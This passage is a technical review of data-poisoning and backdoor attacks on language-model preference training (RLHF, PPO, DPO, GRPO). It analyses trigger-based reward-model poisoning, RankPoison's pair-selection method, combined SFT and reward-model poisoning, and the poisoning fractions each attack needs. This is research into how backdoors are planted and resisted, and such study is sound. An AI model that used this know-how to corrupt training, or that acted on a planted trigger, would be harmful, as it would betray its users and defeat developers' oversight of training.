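In practice, bounding the reward can greatly reduce ordinary reward hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on a clean preference dataset. Lowering the reward ceiling and increasing the KL coefficient tenfold each reduced the reward model's score and led a separate judge to prefer the responses more often. Their best method replaced the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark,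 the resulting model won 70.8% of length-adjusted comparisons with the SFT model, against 0.1% for PPO on the raw scores.

Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave a win rate of 0.0%, no better than leaving them unclipped. This may be because the window moves up as the policy's scores rise and so never sets a fixed ceiling, although rescaling by the running minimum and maximum also uses moving statistics and reached 67.0%. The paper attributes much of the benefit of bounding to PPO's value function, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no value function.

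These results don't transfer directly to poisoned reward models. Under the sigmoid, a response that matches the reference gets 0.5 and no response gets more than 1, so a false reward can exceed an ordinary answer's by at most 0.5. At β = 0.1, this multiplies a behavior's odds by at most exp(5), or about 148, which would raise its frequency from 0.1% to 13%. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, which raises the limit to exp(100), too high to offer any protection. Adjusting β to meet a KL target would undo part of the cap, since β would fall along with the scores.

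Bounding the reward also weakens the competition from good answers. Suppose a poisoned response scores 2.2 points above the reference and an exceptional honest one scores 5 above it. The honest answer leads by 2.8 points on the raw scale, but after the sigmoid the scores are 0.90 and 0.99, and the lead is only 0.09. The sigmoid removes most of the poisoned response's disadvantage against the best answers while preserving most of its advantage over average ones. If the reference scored zero, capping rewards at 5 instead would leave both scores unchanged.

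A bounded score can also be badly wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimized 100 tokens to append to flawed mathematical solutions and raised their score from 0.11 to 0.95 under a process reward model, which grades reasoning step by step.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order α. This divergence averages a power of the probability ratio π/π_ref, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so it penalizes large increases in a rare response's probability far more heavily. The optimal policy no longer multiplies reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward. At α = 2, the multiplier is proportional to how far a response's reward exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get zero probability.

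The paper tested this with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, after raising the reward model's scores to powers of up to 10. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes the tails of the score distribution much heavier. Under the KL penalty, a stronger reward model's score for the policy's responses rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off.

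Such a penalty would also restrain a modest false reward. On a prompt where the target behavior has a base rate of 0.1%, a KL budget of 2 nats lets the policy raise that rate to 39%, while an order-2 Rényi budget of the same size stops it at 8%. The same limit holds back rare responses that really are better, so it slows improvement wherever good answers are uncommon.

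## Why the policy must already produce the behavior

The tilting formula assigns a new probability to every response, including those the reference policy would write once in a billion attempts. PPO and GRPO never calculate that distribution. They sample on-policy, so they learn only from responses the current policy has just written. If none of those responses shows the target behavior, even a very large false reward from the poisoned reward model can't affect the update.

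### How often a rare behavior turns up

If the policy shows the behavior with probability p, a group of n independent responses to the same prompt includes it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the policy produces the behavior in 0.1% of its samples, a GRPO group of 8 has a 0.8% chance of containing it, so it takes about 125 groups on average for the behavior to appear. At a base rate of 5.3%, the chance per group is about 35%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attacks succeeded in every case where the SFT model produced the target in more than 5.3% of its samples.

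In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained five models using GRPO with groups of 8 responses and a program that checked the answers. The attacker supplied some of the prompts and changed nothing else. Before training, the models gave harmful responses to the attacker's kind of prompt 9–25% of the time, so between 53% and 90% of groups for such prompts would have included at least one harmful response. After training, the rate of harmful responses was 60–76%. Training on the ordinary tasks alone raised it by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The attacker didn't need to teach the models the behavior, because GRPO sampled examples of it from the start.

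### How long a rare behavior waits

Even when samples do turn up, ordinary gradient ascent moves slowly on rare behaviors. Sort the responses to a prompt into two kinds, target responses with probability p and all others, and let target responses score D points higher. The average reward is then pD plus a constant. If the policy stores the log-odds ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)), a small change in ℓ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of the average reward is

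dℓ/dt = p(1 − p)D

Here t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor p appears because the behavior contributes to the update only as often as the policy samples it. While p is small, the equation reduces to dp/dt ≈ p²D, which has the solution

p(t) ≈ p₀ / (1 − p₀Dt)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(p₀D), where p₀ is the base rate. The approximation fails shortly before then, but it gives the right waiting time. The behavior's frequency stays near the base rate for most of that period and then rises rapidly.

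*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) states the same rule for a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each action. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. With two actions, both logits move, so the log-odds change twice as fast and the waiting times halve.

The table compares plain gradient ascent with the idealized optimizer that multiplies probabilities by an exponential of the reward, so the log-odds change at the constant rate D. Neither column includes a KL penalty.

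| Base rate | Chance that 8 responses include the behavior | Time to reach 50%, plain gradient | Time to reach 50%, exponential updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 10,000/D | 9.2/D |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,010/D | 6.9/D |
| 1% | 7.7% | 108/D | 4.6/D |
| 5.3% | 35% | 24/D | 2.9/D |

With plain gradient ascent, if a behavior starts at 0.1%, about nine tenths of the time it needs to become common passes before it reaches 1%. A run that stops after a training time of 100/D would raise it only to 0.11%, but the same run would raise a behavior that starts at 1% to 16%, and one that starts at 5.3% to about 99%.

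A KL penalty changes the rate to p(1 − p)(D − β(ℓ − ℓ₀)), where ℓ₀ is the starting log-odds. The penalty term is zero at the start, so it doesn't cause this delay. The penalty determines where the behavior would eventually settle, but if the base rate is low, training may end before the behavior gets there. At D/β = 7, a behavior that starts at 0.1% has an optimum of 52%, but it would still be close to 0.1% at the end of a short run.

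A policy can take longer to learn to exploit a corrupted reward when honest answers also score well. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example, which Mei and Osband revisit, with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing the worst action 94% of the time. When the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, gradient ascent comes close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two starting rates are swapped, it needs more than 7,000. The second-best action gains probability first, and once the policy has settled on it, the best action's advantage is only 0.1.

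*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs sequential problems where the best action's logit keeps falling throughout an initial stage of training. Under a corrupted reward model, a poisoned response could be the best action and a good honest answer the second-best. The policy would learn the honest answer first, and after that the poisoned response would earn only slightly more reward than the honest one.

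Mei and Osband propose a remedy that weights each action's update by its advantage times its surprisal (−log of its probability). In the limiting case where actions with negative advantage drop out, their bound on the time to leave a bad starting point grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The method cannot distinguish a true reward from a false one, so it would presumably speed up learning of a rare poisoned behavior as much as a rare good one.

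Real training can amplify a behavior sooner than the two-kinds calculation predicts. A reward model may give part of the false reward to responses that only partly show the behavior, such as a hesitant answer instead of a refusal. The policy can then approach the target through intermediate responses that it already samples. Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, a behavior can also spread from prompts where it is common to prompts where it is rare. The estimate 1/(pD) therefore fits best when neither effect is present.

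### The attacker's prompts and the model's responses

Even when developers reuse the attacker's prompts for reinforcement learning, the policy still writes every response to them.

Rando and Tramèr identify two effects of a larger poisoned fraction. It makes the reward model more confident in its false preference, and it increases the number of PPO prompts on which harmful behavior earns a high reward, which helps the policy find that behavior. In their dataset, poisoning 0.5% of the conversations gives 212 triggered prompts, and poisoning 5%, roughly the level their attack needed, gives about 2,100. To estimate the second effect, suppose PPO samples one response to each prompt in a single pass. If the policy's base rate of harmful responses is 0.1%, 212 triggered prompts yield an expected 0.2 harmful responses, and 2,100 yield about two. If the base rate is 5.3%, 2,100 prompts yield about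 110.

Adding the trigger "SUDO" to a prompt did not change how harmful a model's responses were unless someone had poisoned its training data. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the content of the prompts made harmful responses fairly common before any training. An attacker limited to prompts may therefore still influence the base rate of harmful responses through the prompts' wording, but an arbitrary trigger word can only mark the prompts where the false reward applies.

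The poisoned pairs may also teach the reward model about responses that the policy never writes. Rando and Tramèr list this as a limitation of their study, because they took their preference pairs from an existing dataset instead of generating the responses with their own models.

### Poisoning supervised fine-tuning and the reward model together

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a poisoned reward model can corrupt the policy without poison in an earlier training stage. They used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Their SFT data combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 4,500 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. To poison one of these refusal examples, they appended "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They report SFT poison as a percentage of the 4,500 refusal examples.

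They trained the reward model on the same public harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, adding the phrase to some prompts and swapping their labels. They then ran PPO for one pass over the same poisoned prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.3. They gave each model 250 held-out harmful requests, with and without the phrase, and inspected the answers for compliance, counting nonsensical answers as non-compliant. They also scored the answers with a clean reward model, since two compliant answers can differ greatly in how much harmful detail they contain.

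| SFT poison | Reward-model poison | Compliance with triggered harmful requests after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | Near zero in all four models |
| 0% | 5% | Near zero |
| 2% | 5% | High in the larger models, near zero in Qwen 1.7B |
| 2% | 10% | Still no effect in Qwen 1.7B |

The gradient p(1 − p)D explains this pattern. Poisoning only the reward model makes D positive on triggered prompts, but a model that has just trained on thousands of refusals almost never complies, so p is close to zero. Poisoning only the SFT data makes p large, but a clean reward model scores harmful answers below refusals, so D is negative. PPO then quickly suppresses the behavior because the policy samples it so often. Only poisoning both gives a large p and a positive D. The paper calls the two attacks complementary rather than additive.

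Very little SFT poison was enough to supply the base rate. When 5% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) made Llama 8B's answers clearly more harmful with the trigger than without it. More SFT poison made the triggered answers even more harmful. The chart of success rates for different combinations of SFT and reward-model poison is poorly labeled, because its caption names Qwen 1.7B, which the paper elsewhere describes as fully resistant. A separate chart of clean reward-model scores for Llama 8B shows the same complementary pattern, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the caption.

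The paper's explanation for Qwen 1.7B's resistance, limited capacity, is incomplete because the same model easily learned the backdoor through DPO. With clean SFT data, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs led it to comply with 92.8% of triggered requests, and poisoning 2% led to 100%. DPO trains directly on the attacker's responses, so the policy doesn't need to produce them first. The small model's protection probably came from the reward model or PPO's sampling, but the experiments don't separate these.

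Clean SFT followed by poisoned DPO also shows how much the sampling requirement matters. Poisoned DPO worked without SFT poison, but adding some helped. When 0.5% of refusal examples and 1% of DPO pairs were poisoned, compliance reached 100% and rose faster than with clean SFT data and 1.5% poisoned DPO pairs. Moving most of the poison to SFT worked less well, and compliance was 60.8% with 2% SFT poison and 0.5% DPO poison.

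In another test, two independent attackers used different triggers on Llama, one poisoning 1% of the SFT refusal examples and the other 3% of the reward model's pairs. After PPO, the SFT attacker's phrase had no measurable effect on how harmful the answers were, and the reward-model attacker's phrase had almost none. The sampling account predicts this, since SFT had made the behavior common on prompts with one phrase while the false reward applied to prompts with the other. The evidence is weaker because the reward-model poison was 3% here and 5% in the main experiments, but it suggests that two uncoordinated attackers threaten PPO less than one attacker using the same amount of poison.

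Sanderson and colleagues then added a DPO stage between SFT and PPO, keeping the reward-model poison at 5%. Clean DPO data suppressed the SFT backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. When the attacker poisoned the DPO data instead of the SFT data, the backdoor lasted through PPO. Clean DPO may have prevented this mainly by returning the policy to a near-zero base rate of the backdoor behavior before PPO began. Qwen 8B gave similar results.

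This experiment is also relevant to the paper's claim that later training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. In the two-stage comparisons, the clean and poisoned runs started from the same backdoored SFT model, so neither revived a backdoor that had already been suppressed. The three-stage experiment suppressed the backdoor first, and training with a reward model poisoned at this level did not revive it, though traces may remain in the weights.

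Clean reinforcement learning removes a backdoor only if it penalizes the behavior. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a GRPO run on a tool-using agent that had been backdoored by poisoning 5% of its SFT data. The reward depended only on task completion, which a compromised agent could still achieve, so it did not penalize the malicious behavior. In the formula, D was close to zero on those samples, so nothing pushed down a high p.

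Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their attack works even with benign SFT data, which seems to conflict with the later finding by Sanderson and colleagues that poisoning only the reward model fails. The disagreement could arise because the policies complied with harmful requests at different rates before PPO. Sanderson and colleagues first trained their models on 4,500 explicit refusals, while Rando and Tramèr used chat responses that annotators had merely judged the less harmful of two. A policy trained on such responses probably complies with harmful requests more often. This can't be confirmed from the published figures, because Sanderson and colleagues measured how often an SFT model trained on clean data complied with triggered requests, while Rando and Tramèr report harmfulness only as reward scores.

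### Which target policies reward poisoning can induce

Even if a learner explores thoroughly enough to find every behavior, some target behaviors still can't be induced with little reward corruption because of how rewards generalize. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) characterizes these cases for linear Markov decision processes.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent repeatedly observes a state and takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. In a linear MDP, a list of numerical features describes each combination of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The attacker watches the agent learn and can alter each reward before the agent receives it, but incurs a penalty equal to the size of the change.

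The paper calls an MDP attackable for a given target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in almost every episode, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as it gains experience. To decide whether an MDP is attackable, the paper asks if substitute rewards exist that satisfy all of these conditions:

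- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is worth more than each alternative by at least some margin ε, counting future rewards.
- The target action keeps its true reward, so the attacker pays nothing when the agent complies.
- The weights that turn features into rewards stay within a fixed size limit.

Let ε* be the largest margin that these conditions allow. The MDP is attackable exactly when ε* is positive, and an ordinary optimization program can compute ε*. If ε* is positive, the attacker applies the substitute rewards only when the agent deviates. The agent learns that deviating is worse and deviates less and less often, so the total cost grows slowly. If ε* is zero or negative, then according to the paper, at least one standard learner would resist any attack whose cost grows that slowly, because a successful attack would supply rewards with a positive margin,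 and no such rewards exist.

In a single-step problem, there may be no linear reward that makes the target action the single best one. Suppose two alternative actions have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target action has (0.5, 0.5). Under any linear reward, the target action earns exactly the average of the other two, so it can never beat both. If the target action had a feature of its own, the attacker could lower the rewards of the alternatives without changing the target action's reward.

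The experiments used three simulated control tasks, each with a target policy that contradicts the task's aim: running backward in Half-Cheetah, climbing the wrong hill in MountainCar, and holding a pendulum sideways instead of upright. The researchers trained a network to approximate each task as a linear MDP. Because this training is random, the same task sometimes produced an attackable approximation and sometimes a robust one. They collected 100 of each and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

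When ε* was positive, the attacker's costs leveled off in every case, and the agent adopted the target behavior in 97–100% of cases. When the calculation predicted robustness, the attack failed to change the agent's behavior in 88–93% of cases. The theorem covers only the linear approximation, and according to the paper, the guarantee may not hold for the original task.

This result does not apply directly to RLHF. A no-regret learner explores enough to learn the reward for every relevant action, whereas PPO samples only outputs its policy already tends to produce. A behavior that is attackable under the theorem may still not emerge in a language model because the policy never samples it. The theorem also assumes an attacker who adjusts rewards throughout training, while poisoned preference data corrupts the reward model before policy training starts.

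The geometric condition may still have a counterpart, since a reward model's score is usually linear in its final features. If those features don't distinguish the target behavior from ordinary responses, no set of poisoned labels can make the model reward that behavior separately. A trigger word may help an attacker partly because it gives the reward model a feature that ordinary prompts lack.

### What raises the base rate without an attacker

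Some target behaviors are common before any poisoning. People ask about migration and soft drinks, so an ordinary model will mention refugees or Coca Cola in some of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a common entity like these. The attacker may also want a particular tone, and a model that often mentions a company may seldom criticize it. The relevant base rate is therefore how often the model produces the whole target behavior on the prompts that developers use for training, which can be much lower than how often it mentions the name.

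Sampling temperature changes how often training encounters a behavior. Temperature rescales the model's log-probabilities before each token is drawn, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely. If a single choice between two tokens decides whether the behavior appears, a temperature of T raises its odds to the power 1/T. A behavior that appears in 0.1% of responses at T = 1 appears in 0.5% at T = 1.3 and 0.005% at T = 0.7. The chance that a group of 8 responses contains it is 0.8% at T = 1, about 4% at T = 1.3, and 0.04% at T = 0.7. Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 but allowed only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. Under such a cutoff, a behavior that needs a token outside those 40 has a base rate of zero.

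Random exploration is least likely to find behaviors that need many unlikely choices. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that it gives every sequence of actions some chance, but that the chance falls exponentially with the number of steps that depart from the agent's usual path. Inserting a brand name may take one or two unusual tokens, but no practical increase in temperature would make a policy write the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found for the Starling reward model.

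Developers sometimes reward exploration. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) describes methods that give an agent an intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, for reaching novel or uncertain situations. Some train a separate policy to collect data that the main policy would be unlikely to generate, then reweight those samples so the main policy can learn from them. In a language model, either approach would cause the reward model to score rare responses sooner. This would help the policy find unusually good answers, but it would also let a poisoned reward model start scoring the target behavior.

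An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities, has a milder effect. Combined with a KL penalty of strength β, a bonus of strength τ raises the reference odds between two responses to the power β/(β + τ). With β = 0.3 and τ = 0.03, if the reference policy chooses one response over another 0.1% of the time, that rate rises to about 0.19% before any difference in reward is counted. The bonus also divides the reward gap by β + τ instead of β, so it slightly weakens the effect of the false reward while making the behavior easier to find.

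## How much poisoned data PPO needs

A base rate above zero gives PPO some harmful samples to learn from. But before the reward model's score changes the policy, PPO rescales the score, subtracts a KL penalty and the value function's prediction, and limits the size of the resulting update. Each of these steps affects how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

### A false reward inside one PPO update

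Suppose a reward model scores a harmful answer 2 points above a refusal whenever the prompt contains the trigger. 5% of training prompts contain the trigger, the policy answers 1% of those harmfully, and each batch has 128 prompts.

PPO first samples one response per prompt. A batch contains about six triggered prompts, so a harmful answer appears in roughly one batch in 16. In the other 15, no response earns the false reward.

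The reward model then gives each finished response one score. The policy gets the full false reward only if its own harmful answers closely resemble the preferred answers in the poisoned pairs.

Many implementations next normalize the scores by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Only the division changes the gap between two responses. If honest scores have a standard deviation of 2, a false reward of 2 points becomes 1, and if their standard deviation is 0.5, it becomes 4. A triggered attack hardly affects the divisor because harmful answers are a small part of the batch. An attack without a trigger that has reached half of all responses would raise the standard deviation from 2 to 2.24, which cuts the false reward from 1 to 0.89. The steps below assume a standard deviation of 1, so the gap remains 2 points.

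PPO usually applies the KL penalty per token, subtracting β · log(π / π_ref) from each token's reward. Over a whole response, the penalty adds up to β times the log of how much more likely the response has become. It is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, so the policy initially receives the full false reward. At β = 0.3, when harmful answers have risen from 1% to 10% of triggered responses, the penalty offsets 0.7 of the false reward's 2 points. It cancels the false reward at 89%, the tilted optimum for these numbers.

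The value function supplies the baseline by predicting the reward at every token. Subtracting the same prediction from the rewards for a harmful answer and a refusal to the same prompt preserves their 2-point gap. But the predictions also determine which tokens receive credit. PPO commonly uses generalized advantage estimation, which multiplies each prediction error by a factor λ, often 0.95, for each token of distance between the error and the token being credited.

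Early in training, that discount can nearly erase a false reward's effect on the choice to comply. A value function that has not yet learned about the trigger predicts an ordinary score throughout a harmful answer, so the whole prediction error comes at the last token. The first token, where the policy chooses to comply, gets 38% of that error in a 20-token answer and 0.6% in a 100-token answer. Once the value function predicts a high score from the first compliant words, the credit moves to those words. The value function needs harmful samples to learn this, and they are scarce when the poisoned fraction is low.

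An untrained value function can also help the attacker. If the poisoned reward model scores refusals to triggered prompts below refusals to ordinary ones, the triggered refusals earn less reward than the value function predicts. PPO then makes them less likely, without favoring any particular response in their place.

Clipping limits what one batch can do with the remaining advantage. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which attacks the navigation policy of a small robot, gives PPO's objective as

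E[ min( r_t · A_t, r̄_t · A_t ) ]

Here A_t is the advantage of token t, r_t is its probability ratio, and r̄_t is the same ratio after clipping. With ε = 0.2, a harmful sample has no further effect once it has made its tokens 20% more likely. If the choice between complying and refusing depends on one token, raising compliance from 1% to 50% takes at least 22 batches that contain a harmful answer. Clipping therefore slows the attack without changing its direction, and a very large false reward is only slightly more effective than a moderate one.

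PPO may take several gradient passes over the same batch before it samples again. These repeated passes can use up the full 20% allowance for a single harmful answer, while one small step might use only a fraction of it. A second pass over the whole set of prompts has a larger effect, because the policy writes new responses and has another chance to produce a harmful one. In papers on poisoning, PPO "epochs" generally refers to passes over the whole set of prompts.

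Rando and Tramèr also added a term that trains the policy on ordinary text during PPO, to preserve its other abilities. This term doesn't depend on the reward, so it neither passes on nor cancels the false part of the reward.

### Poisoning Llama 2 through PPO

Rando and Tramèr ran the full pipeline on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their harmlessness data came from a public Anthropic dataset and contained about 42,500 comparisons. They poisoned randomly chosen pairs with the "SUDO" trigger, then tested each reward model on 2,200 held-out pairs, both with and without the trigger. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher.

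| Poisoned fraction | Triggered training prompts | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A reward model that is right on 74% of pairs would fall to 26% if the trigger reversed every judgement. Poisoning 0.5% of the training pairs causes about two thirds of that drop, and poisoning 5% causes nearly all of it. Accuracy without the trigger never drops, so a developer who checks the reward model on ordinary test pairs would see nothing wrong. Six other triggers, one of them a single dollar sign, gave similar results.

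For the PPO stage, the team used 7B reward models even for 13B policies. They ran each final model on 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, always choosing the most likely next token. They then removed the trigger from the prompts and scored the answers with a clean reward model, so that any difference in score came from the answer alone.

With one pass over the prompts, the trigger made answers from both policy sizes more harmful at a poisoned fraction of 5% and much more harmful at 10%. In several published samples, the models with 4% poison refused triggered requests, some answers at 5% complied, and those at 10% complied in a few words. Average scores on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same, but in some samples the 10% models answered harmful requests without the trigger with only an ellipsis. A reward model trained for harmlessness may score an ellipsis well enough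 to keep the average stable, so stable averages don't prove that the model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger.

Three further tests used 3% poisoned data, an amount that had failed in a single pass over the prompts. The attack worked with two passes, though less well than with 5% in one pass. It also worked when the poisoned data covered only one topic, murder, but the backdoor then had limited effect on other harmful topics. Training for helpfulness along with harmlessness did not help the attack.

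### Why the curve is steep

A larger poisoned fraction widens the harmful answer's reward margin on triggered pairs and puts more triggered prompts into PPO, and these two effects multiply. The accuracies in the table allow a rough estimate of the combined effect. If the margin is normally distributed with the same spread at every poisoned fraction, the 7B accuracies imply an average margin of 0.19 standard deviations at 0.5% poison, 0.30 at 3%, 0.51 at 4%, 0.58 at 5% and 0.61 at 10%. Multiplying each average by the number of triggered prompts gives the total push toward harmful answers in one pass. This push is about 30 times as large at 5% as at 0.5%, although the poisoned fraction is only 10 times as large, and it roughly triples from 3% to 5%.

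The response to that push is even steeper, because the behavior supplies more samples as it becomes more common. Suppose the log-odds grow at a rate of p(1 − p)D, as in the plain-gradient rule from the previous section, with a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that the push at 5% poison is just enough to make half of triggered responses harmful by the end of the pass. Under the same rule, the final share of harmful answers is 1.0% for 0.5% poison, 1.5% for 3%, 4% for 4% and 99% for 10%. An experimenter would see nothing at 3%, perhaps a trace at 4%, and a working backdoor at 5%, even though the push grew smoothly.

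This calculation gives the shape of the curve, but its position depends on the assumed base rate and training length. The calculation also underestimates the effect of a second pass. Two passes at 3% poisoning show the policy about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than one pass at 5%, but the lead is only about half as large. The rule predicts that harmful answers would reach only 3%, yet Rando and Tramèr saw a working attack. The value function could explain part of the difference if it learned about the trigger during the first pass, because the second pass would then credit the right tokens from the start.

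Rando and Tramèr conclude from the comparison that the poisoned fraction matters more than the number of triggered prompts seen in training. The reward-model accuracies suggest this is because repeating a prompt gives the policy more practice but doesn't change the reward margin. The murder attack had an advantage in both margin and practice. At 3% poison, its reward model scored 30.2% on triggered pairs, against 38.2% for random flips, and all of its triggered prompts reinforced answers on one subject.

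The paper also suggests that RLHF resists poison because it already tolerates label noise from honest annotators' disagreements. That can't explain why PPO needs more poisoned data than the reward model, because the reward model learns from the noisy labels and 0.5% poisoned data was enough to corrupt it. Noise could still have helped indirectly, by keeping the gaps between reward scores so small that PPO took a long time to exploit them.

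### An attack on the length of answers

Some target behaviors need a much smaller change in the reward model. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to generate. The attacker could swap preference labels but not alter any text. The experiments built on the same open-source RLHF code as Rando and Tramèr, starting from LLaMA 7B with clean SFT data and a harmlessness dataset of about 330,000 pairs.

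The attack, called RankPoison, selects the pairs to flip in three steps:

- It keeps only pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response, so that a flip rewards length.
- Of these, it keeps the pairs that a clean reward model scores as nearly equal in harmlessness, up to 25% of the dataset. Flipping them does little damage to safety training.
- From the remainder, it flips the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

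The comparison method, random flipping, draws its 5% from the pairs that pass the first step.

| | Clean data | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average answer length after PPO, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | n/a | 57% | 73% |
| Answers classified as harmful | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

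PPO lengthened answers by 36% even though the poisoned reward model had only lost its earlier preference for shorter answers on the test pairs and did not prefer longer ones. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a reward model that favored harmful answers on 62% of triggered pairs had no visible effect in one pass. The difference is probably due to how often the policy samples the rewarded behavior. A false reward initially shifts a behavior at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of sampling that behavior. About half of a policy's samples are longer than its typical answer, so p(1 − p) is close to 0.25 for length. It is 0.001 for harmful answers with a base rate of 0.1%, so the same false reward moves length about 250 times faster than harmfulness at first.

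Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with poisoned fractions of 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. At 1%, neither method made most answers longer than the clean model's. RankPoison needed at least 3% to do so, and its effect weakened above 5%. It weakened because the third step chooses pairs from the 25% that the second step retains, so flipping a larger share means accepting pairs with smaller length differences.

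The size of the score gaps again mattered more than the reward model's accuracy. Without the second step, the reward model favored the longer response in only 1.5 percentage points more of the pairs, but average answer length rose from 86 to 116 tokens and more answers were harmful. In another test, a reward model trained for one epoch favored long responses more often than one trained for two, but PPO against it produced the shortest answers. More passes of PPO against the same reward model lengthened the answers further.

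Another version of the attack used "How" in the question as its trigger. With random flips, the reward model favored the longer response on 59% of triggered test pairs, up from 33% on clean data, but the policy's answers to such questions grew only from 65 to 67 tokens. With RankPoison, the reward model favored the longer response on 65% of those pairs, and the answers grew to 81 tokens. Answers to questions without "How" also grew, from 62 to 71 tokens, perhaps because a common question word distinguishes the poisoned prompts less clearly than "SUDO" does.

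RankPoison worked about as well on LLaMA 13B. On the Anthropic harmlessness data, it lengthened answers from 42 to 55 tokens, while random flips had no effect. Neither method did much on OPT-6.7B, an older model. When the poisoning targeted exclamation marks instead of length, 76% of the poisoned model's output contained them, against 1.7% for a model trained on clean preferences. If those figures are shares of responses, the odds differ by a factor of about 190. Because the baseline is a clean PPO model, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from poisoned training amplifying the SFT model's habits and how much from clean training suppressing them.

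### What DPO skips

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is considered easier to poison than PPO. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models on the same Anthropic harmlessness data, using a trigger and flipped labels. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, while PPO needs at least 4%. Rando and Tramèr put the PPO threshold at about 5%.

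Rando and Tramèr's 5% is for pairs chosen at random, while the 0.5% is for pairs chosen with knowledge of the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a DPO policy on clean data, ranked all pairs by how strongly it had come to favor the preferred response over the rejected one, and flipped the top-ranked pairs. The table gives results for Llama 2 after five epochs. The score gap is how much lower a clean reward model scored the answers when the trigger was present. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

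| Poisoned fraction | Score gap, random | Score gap, selected | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

With random flips, DPO's curve looks much like PPO's. After two epochs instead of five, the score gap was 0.41 with 4% of the data poisoned and 2.12 with 5%, so the backdoor emerged at about the same fraction as Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. Such a steep rise can therefore occur without reinforcement learning.

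Sanderson and colleagues, who ran both optimizers with the same kind of data, did find a large difference. After SFT on clean data, DPO reached 100% compliance with triggered requests once 2% of its pairs were flipped at random, but the attack on PPO failed even with 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned. DPO's advantage for the attacker seems to depend on the starting model and is greatest when that model almost never shows the target behavior.

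The optimal policy doesn't explain this advantage, because DPO derives its loss from the tilting formula and so aims at the same policy as PPO when the implied score gaps are equal. At β = 0.1, raising a behavior from 0.1% to 50% requires a score lead of 0.69 points. With that lead, DPO assigns the flipped preference a probability of only 67%, so the policy can change a great deal before it has learned the poisoned pairs well.

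Unlike PPO, DPO trains on the attacker's responses, so it does not have to sample the behavior, score a response the reward model has never seen, or wait for a value function to learn about the trigger. In the example with two kinds of response, DPO's initial push on the log-odds is about β/2 whether the base rate is 1% or 0.001%, while PPO's push, p(1 − p)D, is about a thousand times smaller at the lower rate.

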